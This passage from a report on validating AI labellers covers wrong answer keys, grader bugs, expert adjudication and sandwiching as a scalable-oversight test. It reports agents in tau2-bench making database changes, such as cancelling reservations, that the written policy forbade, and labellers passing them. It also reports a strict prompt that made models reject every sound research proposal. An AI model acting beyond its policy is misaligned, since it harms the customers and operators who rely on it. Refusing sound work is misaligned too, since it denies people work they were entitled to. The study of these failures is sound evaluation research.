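| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

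When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, it reached a kappa of 0.86 on questions it could answer but only 0.16 on those it could not. On the questions it could not answer, its kappa was higher with no reference (0.30), presumably because a wrong reference led it to reject correct responses. With the expert's answer as the reference, it was 0.83. Results were similar when GPT-4o marked one response at a time, with a kappa on the questions it had got wrong of 0.13 using its own answer and 0.81 using the expert's.

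The experts' answers helped mainly because they were correct. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the five labellers GPT-4o's answers as references, on questions where people had confirmed that those answers were right. The average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the experts' answers, 0.46 for no reference and 0.21 for references edited to be wrong. Checking a model's answer may therefore be nearly as good as writing one from scratch, and it should usually be quicker.

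The kappas with expert references may be somewhat too high. The annotators saw the same expert answers as the labeller when they marked the responses, so a mistake in an answer could have misled both. Such mistakes could explain some of the agreement, but probably not a rise from 0.16 to 0.83, because the professionals checked the answers carefully.

This is a serious problem when a labeller marks the outputs of a stronger model. A stronger model is most useful on questions the labeller can't answer, which are also the questions the labeller marks least reliably. Suppose a labeller's marks are right 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% of the time on the rest. If it can answer nine in ten of the questions in a validation test, it scores 91.5%. If it then marks a stronger model's answers to a set of questions and can answer only three in ten of them itself, its accuracy falls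 to 70.5%, 21 points below its test score.

Researchers can guard against this by asking the labeller to answer every test question itself, then reporting its labelling accuracy separately for the questions it answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered incorrectly is the better guide to how well it will label a stronger model's hardest outputs. Researchers should also test the labeller with the same kind of reference it will have in use, because a score obtained with an expert's answer is very weak evidence of how well the labeller will work without one.

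A reference answer from a stronger model can also help. Subramanian gave 14 cheap labellers a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 and asked whether each response's final answer agreed with it. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. However, these labels depend on GPT-5.6 being right, and the strongest available model has no stronger model to supply its reference answers. Good results on checkable questions also may not carry over to uncheckable ones.

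### Errors in the answer key

The answer key can itself contain errors. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with MT-Bench, and when Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 for maths and reasoning, they found that 15 either were wrong or reached a correct final answer through invalid reasoning.

Keys written by people can be wrong as well. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks in which every problem should have a definite answer. Each problem went to someone who worked in its subfield. The auditor first checked whether the question was well posed and the reference answer correct. If so, the auditor decided whether the model had really got it wrong or the grader had rejected a correct answer. The September 2026 paper gives these counts:

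| Benchmark | Flawed question or reference answer | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of 308 cases. The last two benchmarks don't quite belong in this total, because auditors reviewed every question in them, whereas in the other four auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. According to the paper's appendix, the total excludes these two benchmarks, but the published figure includes them. Without them, the model was at fault in 12 of 250 cases, a similar proportion.

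Many grader errors were very simple. In a PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader compared their form and gave no credit. Flawed questions were often missing an assumption. One CritPt problem asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions it used, and the two lead to answers that differ by a factor of four.

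Scores rose sharply after the corrections. The best evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter physics problems. The auditors repaired 29 questions, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.5% to 78.1%.

The rise on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol's score went from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, all chosen from those it had failed in an earlier run. Removing that many failures could by itself raise the score to as much as 82%. The removed questions were flawed, but nobody looked for flaws in the questions the model had passed. Some of those may have a wrong reference answer that the model happened to match.

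Other audits of Humanity's Last Exam have reached similar conclusions. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. They also cite *HLE-Verified* (2026), which reports substantially higher scores after experts corrected the exam. *HLE-Verified* separates verified, revised and uncertain items, so researchers can choose which to trust.

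An answer key can also be wrong because of a bug in the program that produced it. RuleArena Tax is a benchmark in which models work out how much tax someone owes. One step subtracts one line of the tax form from another, and the instructions are to enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, the program left the result at −1,090, so the key lists a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owes $703. When Xiao and Cai fixed this step, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed.

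Xiao and Cai found an even more damaging bug in a scorer for another set of tax questions, part of a collection called LegalBench. The scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the right answer was zero. It had accepted only 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models. After Xiao and Cai fixed both problems, it accepted between 87 and 91 of the same answers.

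The program that reads a labeller's verdict needs checking too. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first run recorded a small model as giving 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers to trivia questions. The program searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside every "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed only because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers. Checking for impossible totals like this takes a few minutes and should come before any other analysis.

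### How a wrong key changes scores and rankings

Errors in a key distort a labeller's score in the same way as the mistakes of a fallible person. If every item has two possible labels and the key is wrong on a share e of them, a perfect labeller scores only 1 − e. As with people, the ranking of labellers survives if their errors are independent of the key's, but shared errors can reverse it. Each of the key's errors that a labeller shares earns it a point that it does not deserve, and each one that it avoids costs it a point. A labeller therefore looks better than it is whenever it shares more than half of the key's errors. Take 100 items with a key that is wrong on 10, and three labellers:

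| Labeller | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes 8 mistakes, all shared with the key | 92% | 98% |
| Makes 8 mistakes, none shared with the key | 92% | 82% |

The perfect labeller ranks second. The other two are equally accurate, but their scores are 16 points apart. Errors like these are most likely when a related model wrote the key, or when the labeller saw the key during training and learned its mistakes.

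When the answer key to a question in a test like JudgeBench is wrong, the response marked "right" is actually wrong. If the other response is right, the pair's label is reversed and a perfect labeller loses the point. If both responses are wrong, neither verdict is correct and a perfect labeller can only guess.

Selecting hard questions can raise the share of questions with wrong keys, because it removes many good questions and keeps some of the bad ones. For example, a set of 1,000 questions might include 20 with a wrong key. If a strong model's answers always match the key on 800 questions, selecting for difficulty drops those 800, which are likely to include few of the 20 bad ones. Even if 10 bad questions are dropped, the other 10 make up 5% of the remaining 200, up from 2% of the original set.

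Even a few wrongly labelled pairs matter when labellers score as highly as they now do on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 94.7% is equivalent to getting about 19 of 350 pairs wrong. If 3% of the pairs had reversed labels, more than half of those apparent errors could be errors in the answer key. A new labeller that scored 96% might be more accurate, or its answers might just match more of the key's errors.

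Fixing flawed question-answering benchmarks has also changed how models rank. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol was last of three models before the audit, with 26.5%, and first after it, with 90.2%. Its final lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.3 points. The audit may have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol because it removed flawed questions that the model had failed. The result is therefore better evidence that the original 20-point gap was wrong than that GPT-5.6-Sol is better at physics. The order of the three models also changed on the LegalBench tax questions, although Xiao and Cai used the same model responses before and after the fix.

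### Finding the bad items

Few researchers can afford to have experts check thousands of questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of which models got which questions right to decide which questions to check first. Models that do well overall should tend to do better on each question. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones do, the question, the answer key or the grader may be wrong.

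Each question's score is the average of how strongly success on it correlates with success on each of the other questions. Experts review the lowest-scoring questions first. In a test on nine benchmarks, they checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each, and found real flaws in 84% of those from the worst benchmark. The method also helped identify 16 more invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that other researchers had already cleaned. One had a grader that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". In a Thai exam, the scanning software had misread the numeral seven as three, which left a question with no correct option.

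These flaws badly distorted the GSM8K ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the revision.

The method finds questions on which strong models disagree with the key, so it can miss those where the models make the same mistake as the key. It can also flag a good question that needs a different skill from the rest of the test. It needs a large, varied group of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Someone testing a labeller could make the same kind of table with labellers instead of models, but may struggle to find that many different ones.

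An AI model can do the first review of suspicious items. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer key and some models' responses. About 30 of the questions were invalid, nearly all because of grading faults, and 98% of those that o1 flagged were invalid. But these faults are fairly easy to spot, because o1 only had to notice that two answers meant the same thing. It may do worse on hard questions where the key itself is wrong, for the same reason that labellers do.

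If there is time to check only some items by hand, it is best to start with those where several strong labellers contradict the key. But people should also check a random sample of the items where the labellers and the key agree. Otherwise they will find errors in the key that lower the labellers' scores but miss those that raise them.

### When the check measures the wrong thing

An answer key can be completely right and still give the wrong labels, because it records the final answer when the labeller is supposed to judge something else, such as the method. Xiao and Cai give an example from DeonticBench, a benchmark that includes programs for calculating tax. Alice and her father Bob, who depends on her, should each count for a $2,000 allowance. The program omits Alice's allowance and counts Bob's twice, so it still reaches the correct total of $4,000. A check of the total would pass this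 program, so a labeller that noticed both mistakes would be marked wrong.

Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the labels. If they only record whether the final figure is right, it is fair to mark the labeller wrong by the key. If a developer will use them to train a model to reason well, the key rewards reasoning that happened to work once and will fail for the next family. Some evidence also suggests that a correct answer makes labellers less careful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study in which labellers found only 45% of the defects in the steps that led to a correct answer.

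Some checks leave out part of the task. A task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, requires an agent to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the correct cost but the wrong budget decision. The automatic check gave these replies full marks because it covered only the cost.

Im compared several checks on the same work. The tasks came from tau2-bench, in which an AI agent deals with a simulated airline or shop customer, and has to follow a written policy when it changes anything in a database. Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored each of them in four ways:

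- The benchmark's own check compared the final database, and any actions that the task required, with a stored correct result.
- A labeller, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the log of the agent's actions, and returned a pass or a fail.
- The same labeller did this again with the policy document in its prompt.
- A simple rule, with no AI model, checked whether the agent had changed the database when it should have, and had left it alone when it should not.

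When the labeller judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2% of conversations, and nearly all the disagreements went the same way. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. One of those 929 was polite and ended smoothly, but the agent had cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

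To find out which checks were right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a change that it should not have made. Im also tried two stronger labellers on these 120 conversations, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, all the labellers read the full conversation, and agreement is an estimate for all 2,160:

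| Check | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
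| Benchmark's own check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Giving the labellers the policy document did not solve the problem. The two weaker labellers still passed almost everything. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, so a test on those alone would have given it a perfect score, but it also wrongly failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes by definition. Im counted a change as forbidden if people had judged the decision wrong and the benchmark expected no change, and the rule flags any change the benchmark did not expect. The rule's agreement with people on the task is more informative, and it was no worse than the best labeller's. But the rule doesn't check what the agent changed. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which people judged the decision to change the database wrong. In most of the other 29,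 the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but got the details or the timing wrong.

The benchmark's own check has a different weakness, because it ignores how the agent reached the result. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, which found that between 8% and 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though the database ended up in the correct state. For example, an agent that skips a required step would pass if the customer happened to meet the conditions. So the check is a reasonable reference for a labeller that judges results, but a poor one for a labeller that judges whether the agent followed the rules.

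Im's human labels also aren't a very good reference for whether the agent followed the policy. Im and a colleague did the labelling, and they often disagreed on this question. After they met to agree on the criteria and judged again, their kappa was still only 0.31, compared with 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. None of the four original checks matched the final policy labels as well as a rule that always answers "compliant", which would be right about 69% of the time. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a separate check on the log. Part of the question could then be checked directly, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before it cancelled the booking, and less would be left to human judgement.

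## Building a reference from expert judgement

Many labels have a right answer that nobody can look up or compute, such as whether a scan shows early disease or whether an experiment could test its hypothesis. The best reference for these usually comes from specialists. But specialists also disagree, so the reference needs a way to settle disagreements, such as adjudication through discussion or a further expert's decision.

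### Choosing the experts and collecting their labels

Experience alone does not make someone's judgement accurate. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI turns expert judgement into automated evaluations. It cites a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, which found that expert intuition can be trusted when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results gets that feedback, but someone who forecasts politics decades ahead gets very little. Anyone recruiting a panel should therefore ask how the candidates would have learned of their mistakes.

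Forum AI gives candidate experts trial cases, some already scored and some ambiguous, and looks at how carefully they reason rather than whether they reach the expected answer. It also prefers people whose jobs expose their conclusions to challenge.

Each expert should then label the items alone, without seeing labels from the AI or anyone else. A doctor who has just read that a patient's risk score is 4 may go through the notes looking for four points. To avoid this, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) hid all existing answers from the physicians who recalculated such scores for *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*.

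When Forum AI's experts disagree, a senior expert settles the label. If they keep disagreeing on the same criterion, the company takes this as a sign that the definition is unclear and rewrites it. When the definition is clear but the experts hold different, reasonable views, Goldfarb and colleagues refer the item to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. This always produces a label, but the label may only show which view had more supporters in the group, so it is more honest to mark such an item as unresolved.

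A labeller can still be validated when experts leave some items unresolved. Suppose experts settle 90 of 100 items and the labeller is right on 81 of them. Its accuracy on the settled items is 90%. If the other ten have right answers, its accuracy on the full set is between 81% and 91%, and reporting that range is better than dropping the ten without saying so.

Researchers should keep each expert's original label, the final label, and the reason for any change. Without the original labels, they cannot tell later whether a discussion corrected mistakes or just made people agree.

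### Majority vote and adjudication

A majority vote is cheaper than adjudication and often good enough. Suppose three experts each label the same 1,000 items with one of two labels, each expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will all agree on about 520 items and be right on 512 of these. They will split two to one on the other 480, and the majority will be right on 384. The vote is therefore right on 896 items, or 89.6%.

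An adjudicator who got 95% of the 480 splits right would be right on 456 of them, compared with 384 for the majority, which would bring the reference to 96.8%. An adjudicator who got only 80% right would add nothing, because the majority already does that well. Under these assumptions, a two-to-one majority is exactly as accurate as a single expert, so an adjudicator is worth paying for only if they get more than 80% of the splits right. In practice, the splits will include many of the hardest items, so the adjudicator and the majority will probably both do worse on them than these figures suggest.

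An adjudicator or a discussion has an advantage over a majority vote when one expert has noticed something the others missed. Suppose three doctors grade a photograph of a retina, and only one sees a tiny haemorrhage. A vote would discard the correct label. If the doctors talk, the one who saw the haemorrhage can point it out, and the other two will probably change their minds.

Discussion helps much less when everyone has seen the same evidence but weighs it differently. Most judgements about research depend partly on how people weigh the evidence, so they are a hard test for the procedure.

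### Researchers judging AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged them, and four researchers judged the proposals for each question.

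Working alone, each researcher scored every proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

To see whether the labels had improved, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, they agreed 68% of the time. The full results show that discussion did not help across the board:

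| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Without the confidence filter, agreement fell slightly. One explanation is that the researchers learned from talking to a colleague which of their opinions they should be confident in. But the two figures for strong confidence come from only 70 and 58 comparisons, so the nine-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

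The difference was larger when a strongly confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. For proposals that answered different questions, agreement on these clear preferences was 59% before discussion and 79% after. This is better evidence that discussion helps, but it is not conclusive because a few proposals appear in many of the pairs.

Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging the two partners' original scores could have replaced the discussion. Averaging gave 57% agreement, compared with 59% for one strongly confident researcher alone and 68% after discussion. The samples are again small, but having partners explain their scores to each other seems to have worked better than averaging them.

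The recorded discussions help explain why. Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Conversation can often clear up problems like these, which made up about a third of the total.

Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and many of those needed an experiment to settle. In a further 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion, or combined them differently. Experiments can't resolve these differences in judgement, so an adjudicator's decision would only add another opinion.

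### How Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Each label comes from one researcher, who was strongly confident in their scores for both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which cut the set to 92.

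Baig and colleagues then had to estimate how often other researchers would agree with the labels. This was difficult because the two proposals answered different questions in 74 of the 92 pairs, and often no researcher outside the original discussions had scored both. So they took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as preferred.

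For example, suppose the label comes from a researcher who gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. If one outsider gave A a 3 and another gave B a 2, that counts as agreement. If both gave a 3, the pair is tied and is excluded. The estimate was 77%, based on the 85 untied pairs.

This method probably makes agreement look slightly too low, because some people score more harshly than others. A strict researcher might give a good proposal a 2 while a generous one gives a weak proposal a 3, even if both would prefer the good proposal when shown the two together. Baig and colleagues therefore also report the more usual measure, which counts only pairs where a single outside researcher scored both proposals. That gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. (The paper contains another 83%, based on 18 comparisons between proposals for the same question.)

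The 77% also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When Baig and colleagues chose the pairs to remove at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. When they removed the four most common proposals, the estimate on the remaining 52 pairs was about 70%.

None of these figures measures how often the researchers were right. The paper calls 77% the "accuracy" of experienced researchers, but it is the rate at which they agreed with another researcher's label. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. On 16 pairs, most of the outside comparisons disagreed with the label. An adjudicator might well have reversed some of those 16 labels, but the benchmark marks a model wrong whenever it disagrees with one.

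### What the model scores mean

The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and the other 18 scored between 41% and 59%. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing, though its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

Fable 5 did poorly on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but this may be fixable. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, the models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they and the researchers had the same instructions to ignore this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

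One objection to the comparison with people is that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is very little for judging a four-month project, and the researchers seem to have been rushed, since many of their disagreements came from misreading. The models worked only from the proposals and the rubric. More time and a chance to look up earlier work might change both the labels and the models' scores.

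The researchers also had an advantage in this comparison, because they discussed their labels with a colleague and the models did not. Before discussion, even strongly confident researchers with a clear preference agreed with outsiders only 59% of the time on proposals for different questions. The results therefore show that models do worse than researchers who have discussed a proposal, but don't show whether they do worse than a researcher working alone.

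The newer models in the test were not consistently better than the older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. The models were poor at predicting this panel's preferences, but nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell whether the models could pick the ones that would lead to better research.

### What adjudication cannot fix

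Adjudication corrects only the mistakes that someone on the panel disputes. Experts who trained in the same places and read the same textbooks can all make the same mistake, which adjudication would then miss.

Suppose again that three experts label 1,000 items. On 100 of these, a misconception they all learned leads them to the same wrong answer. On the other 900, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each expert is therefore right on 81% of all items. Even if an adjudicator settles every split correctly, the reference can be no more than 90% accurate, because the experts don't split on the 100 items they all get wrong. If three experts with the same 81% accuracy made independent errors, the same adjudicator would produce a reference more than 99% accurate.

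Agreement figures would make the panel with the worse reference look more reliable. Any two experts who share the misconception would agree on about 84% of items, compared with 69% for any two independent experts.

The best protection against shared errors is to choose experts with different training. Forum AI tries to include a range of professional backgrounds on each panel. All ten of the TASTE researchers came from two AI safety organisations, so they may well share some views that other specialists would reject. Checking some unanimous labels against the truth is also worthwhile when it later becomes known, as when a biopsy follows a scan.

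Discussion can create new errors too. A junior doctor may defer to a consultant, or a researcher may give in to a more persistent colleague. Agreement then rises even if the label gets worse. This kind of conformity may partly explain why agreement among the SummEval experts rose once they could see each other's scores.

The TASTE design guards quite well against one partner giving in to the other, because it measures agreement with people outside the discussion. If one partner had just given in, outsiders would have no reason to agree more. Researchers with only one panel can check the original labels to see whose view usually prevailed. If the most senior person's view nearly always did, the researchers can give some of the disputed items to an outside expert without revealing who held which view.

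A third way to spoil the reference is to keep only the items on which experts agree. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier. Suppose experts agree on 600 of 1,000 items, and a labeller is right on 95% of those but only 65% of the rest. A test built from the 600 would measure its accuracy as 95%, but a developer who used it on all 1,000 would get 83%.

### Labels borrowed from peer review

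Experts sometimes produce usable labels in the course of their normal work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference where reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall quality. The benchmark tests whether AI models can spot unsound experiments before anyone runs them, so it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results.

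Filtering reduced 35,209 submissions to 1,099 proposals. A paper stayed in only if its reviewers were reasonably confident and gave similar soundness scores. Papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more counted as sound, those with 2 or less counted as unsound, and those in between were left out. Other checks, such as whether the extracted plan matched the paper, removed more.

With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt, which told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals they approved from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, the best model under the ordinary prompt, rejected every sound proposal under the stricter one.

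The labels have a weakness because the reviewers had read the whole paper, while the models saw only the plan. A reviewer might have marked a paper down because the results did not support its claims, even though the plan was fine. The benchmark would then count a model as wrong for correctly approving the plan.

Ho and colleagues checked this by having 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, without seeing the reviewers' labels. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. That is lower than 74.0%, so the missing results may account for some of the apparent errors, although the two figures also cover different sets of proposals. Most of the models' excessive approval still seems real. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

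Leaving out the borderline papers makes the poor results more convincing, if anything. The models failed to reject proposals that several reviewers had clearly marked as unsound, and they would probably find the borderline ones even harder. A high score would have been much less convincing, because it would have covered only the clear cases.

### The trap of re-checking only disagreements

If experts review only the items where the labeller disagrees with the existing answer key, the labeller's score will be too high. This approach does save expensive expert time and find errors in the key efficiently, since labels on which the two agree are probably right.

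Ye and colleagues used this approach on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the original answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times, and accepted a new answer when at least four runs agreed. Physicians then recalculated 50 of the items on which the old and new answers differed most. The new answers matched the physicians' on 74% of these items, and the old ones on 20%.

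This is strong evidence that the new answers are better where the two sets differ most. But neither figure is an accuracy rate for the whole benchmark, because the 50 items were the worst disputes. The physicians also did not recalculate items where the old and new answers agreed, so any mistakes GPT-4 and Gemini shared would remain. Leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher when graded against the new answers. Most of that rise is probably real, but some could come from mistakes those models share with Gemini.

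Re-checking only the items where a labeller and the answer key disagree can leave the labeller's score too high. Suppose there are 1,000 items with two possible labels. The key is wrong on 50 of them and the labeller is wrong on 100, so the labeller's true accuracy is 90%. If the labeller's mistakes include all 50 of the key's, the two disagree only on the labeller's other 50 mistakes, and the labeller scores 95%. Experts re-check those 50 items and find that the key was right every time, so the score stays at 95%, five percentage points above the true accuracy.

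Now suppose the errors are independent. The labeller will share about 5 of the key's 50 mistakes (10%) and make 95 others. It disagrees with the key on those 95 items and on the 45 where only the key is wrong, so it scores 86%. The re-check corrects those 45 errors in the key, which raises the score to 90.5%.

| | All 50 of the key's errors shared | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Items re-checked | 50 | 140 |
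| Score before the re-check | 95% | 86% |
| Score after the re-check | 95% | 90.5% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If the experts are right about every item they re-check, the only errors left in the key are those that the labeller shares. The final score therefore exceeds the labeller's true accuracy by the share of items on which the labeller and the key are both wrong. This can also put labellers in the wrong order. A labeller with 80 errors, none of them shared with the key, would score 92%, behind the one with 100 errors that scored 95%.

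Experts can estimate the number of shared errors by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the case with 50 shared errors, the labeller and the key agree on 950 items, of which 50 (about 5%) are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about five wrong items. If experts found five, they would estimate about 48 errors across all the agreements, which would lower the labeller's estimated accuracy from 95% to about 90%.

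If errors are independent, only 5 of the 860 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 100 would most likely contain no errors. Finding none makes an error rate much above 3% unlikely, though some of the unsampled agreements could still be wrong. The 90.5% could then be too high by two or three points, but not by much more.

The experts should see the sampled agreements mixed in with the disagreements, without either label attached. If they know that every item is in dispute, they may look harder for mistakes in the key than they otherwise would. Where possible, they should also come from a different background from whoever wrote the key, because an expert who would make the same mistakes will confirm them.

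## Sandwiching: checking non-experts against experts

Experts can label only a limited number of items. A developer might have expert labels for 500 items and need labels for another million, which will have to come from people or models that know less. Sandwiching tests how well these labellers do with help from a model that knows more than they do, by having experts check their labels.

### Cotra's proposal

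Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the test in 2021. Cotra worried that a language model can have more knowledge of a subject than its supervisors without its answers reliably reflecting that knowledge. GPT-3, a leading model at the time, was trained on a lot of medical research but also on a lot of bad advice from the internet. Someone without medical training could not easily tell which of the two an answer was based on.

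Sandwiching gets its name from the model's position between two groups of people. The model ranks above non-experts, who understand the task but don't know enough to do it or to check the model's work, and below experts, who can do both. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, for example by cross-examining it or splitting the problem into parts. In one of Cotra's examples, people who barely know French supervise a model that translates between French and English, and people fluent in both languages provide the standard.

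The experts must not contribute until the non-experts have finished. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this rule as a ban on any expert input, including anything experts have already written. In the medical example, that rules out textbooks as well as doctors. The ban is meant to imitate a question that nobody can answer yet. If a doctor wrote a checklist for the non-experts, their success would show that the checklist works, but that wouldn't help with questions where no doctor knows what to put on a checklist.

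The non-experts also have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough. The experts mark the results only after that, and the researchers can then change the method and try again. But each round of marks reveals some of what the experts know. After ten rounds, a method may work only on those questions, so the last round should use new ones.

A good result validates a procedure for labelling items when the right answers are unknown, but it doesn't validate any single label. Suppose non-experts label 1,000 items with a model's help, and experts find that 860 of the labels are correct. On similar items that no expert sees, the procedure should give the right label about 86% of the time, but nobody will know which labels are wrong. The figure applies to the whole procedure, including the people, the model, the instructions and the time limit, so switching to a cheaper model would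 require a new test.

The 86% means little without the scores that the non-experts and the model each get alone. If the non-experts score 60% and the model scores 70%, the procedure has improved on both. If the model scores 88% alone, the non-experts have made its labels worse.

### Where the AI labeller comes in

An AI labeller can assist the non-expert, who reads its opinion, questions it and gives the final label. The test then measures the person and the labeller together, so a good score does not show that the labeller would do well alone.

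The labeller can also take the non-expert's place and judge the outputs of a stronger model, with or without help from other models. This measures the labeller's own accuracy where it is most likely to fail. Krumdick and colleagues found that labellers are poor at grading answers to questions they cannot answer themselves, and this version of sandwiching can test whether a particular kind of help fixes that.

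Some researchers also replace the experts with a model. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a structured series of multiple-choice questions helps people without software training specify the website they want. In the main experiments, one model played the user and another marked the finished document by counting how many of the user's requirements it met. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, it met 55.4% of the requirements with the multiple-choice questions and 35.9% with an ordinary conversation. The ordinary conversation was a weak baseline, since a standard coding tool that asked no questions reached 46.4%. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated users against real ones and validated the marking model separately. This design badly needs both checks because it has no expert to notice the marking model's mistakes.

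### The first test

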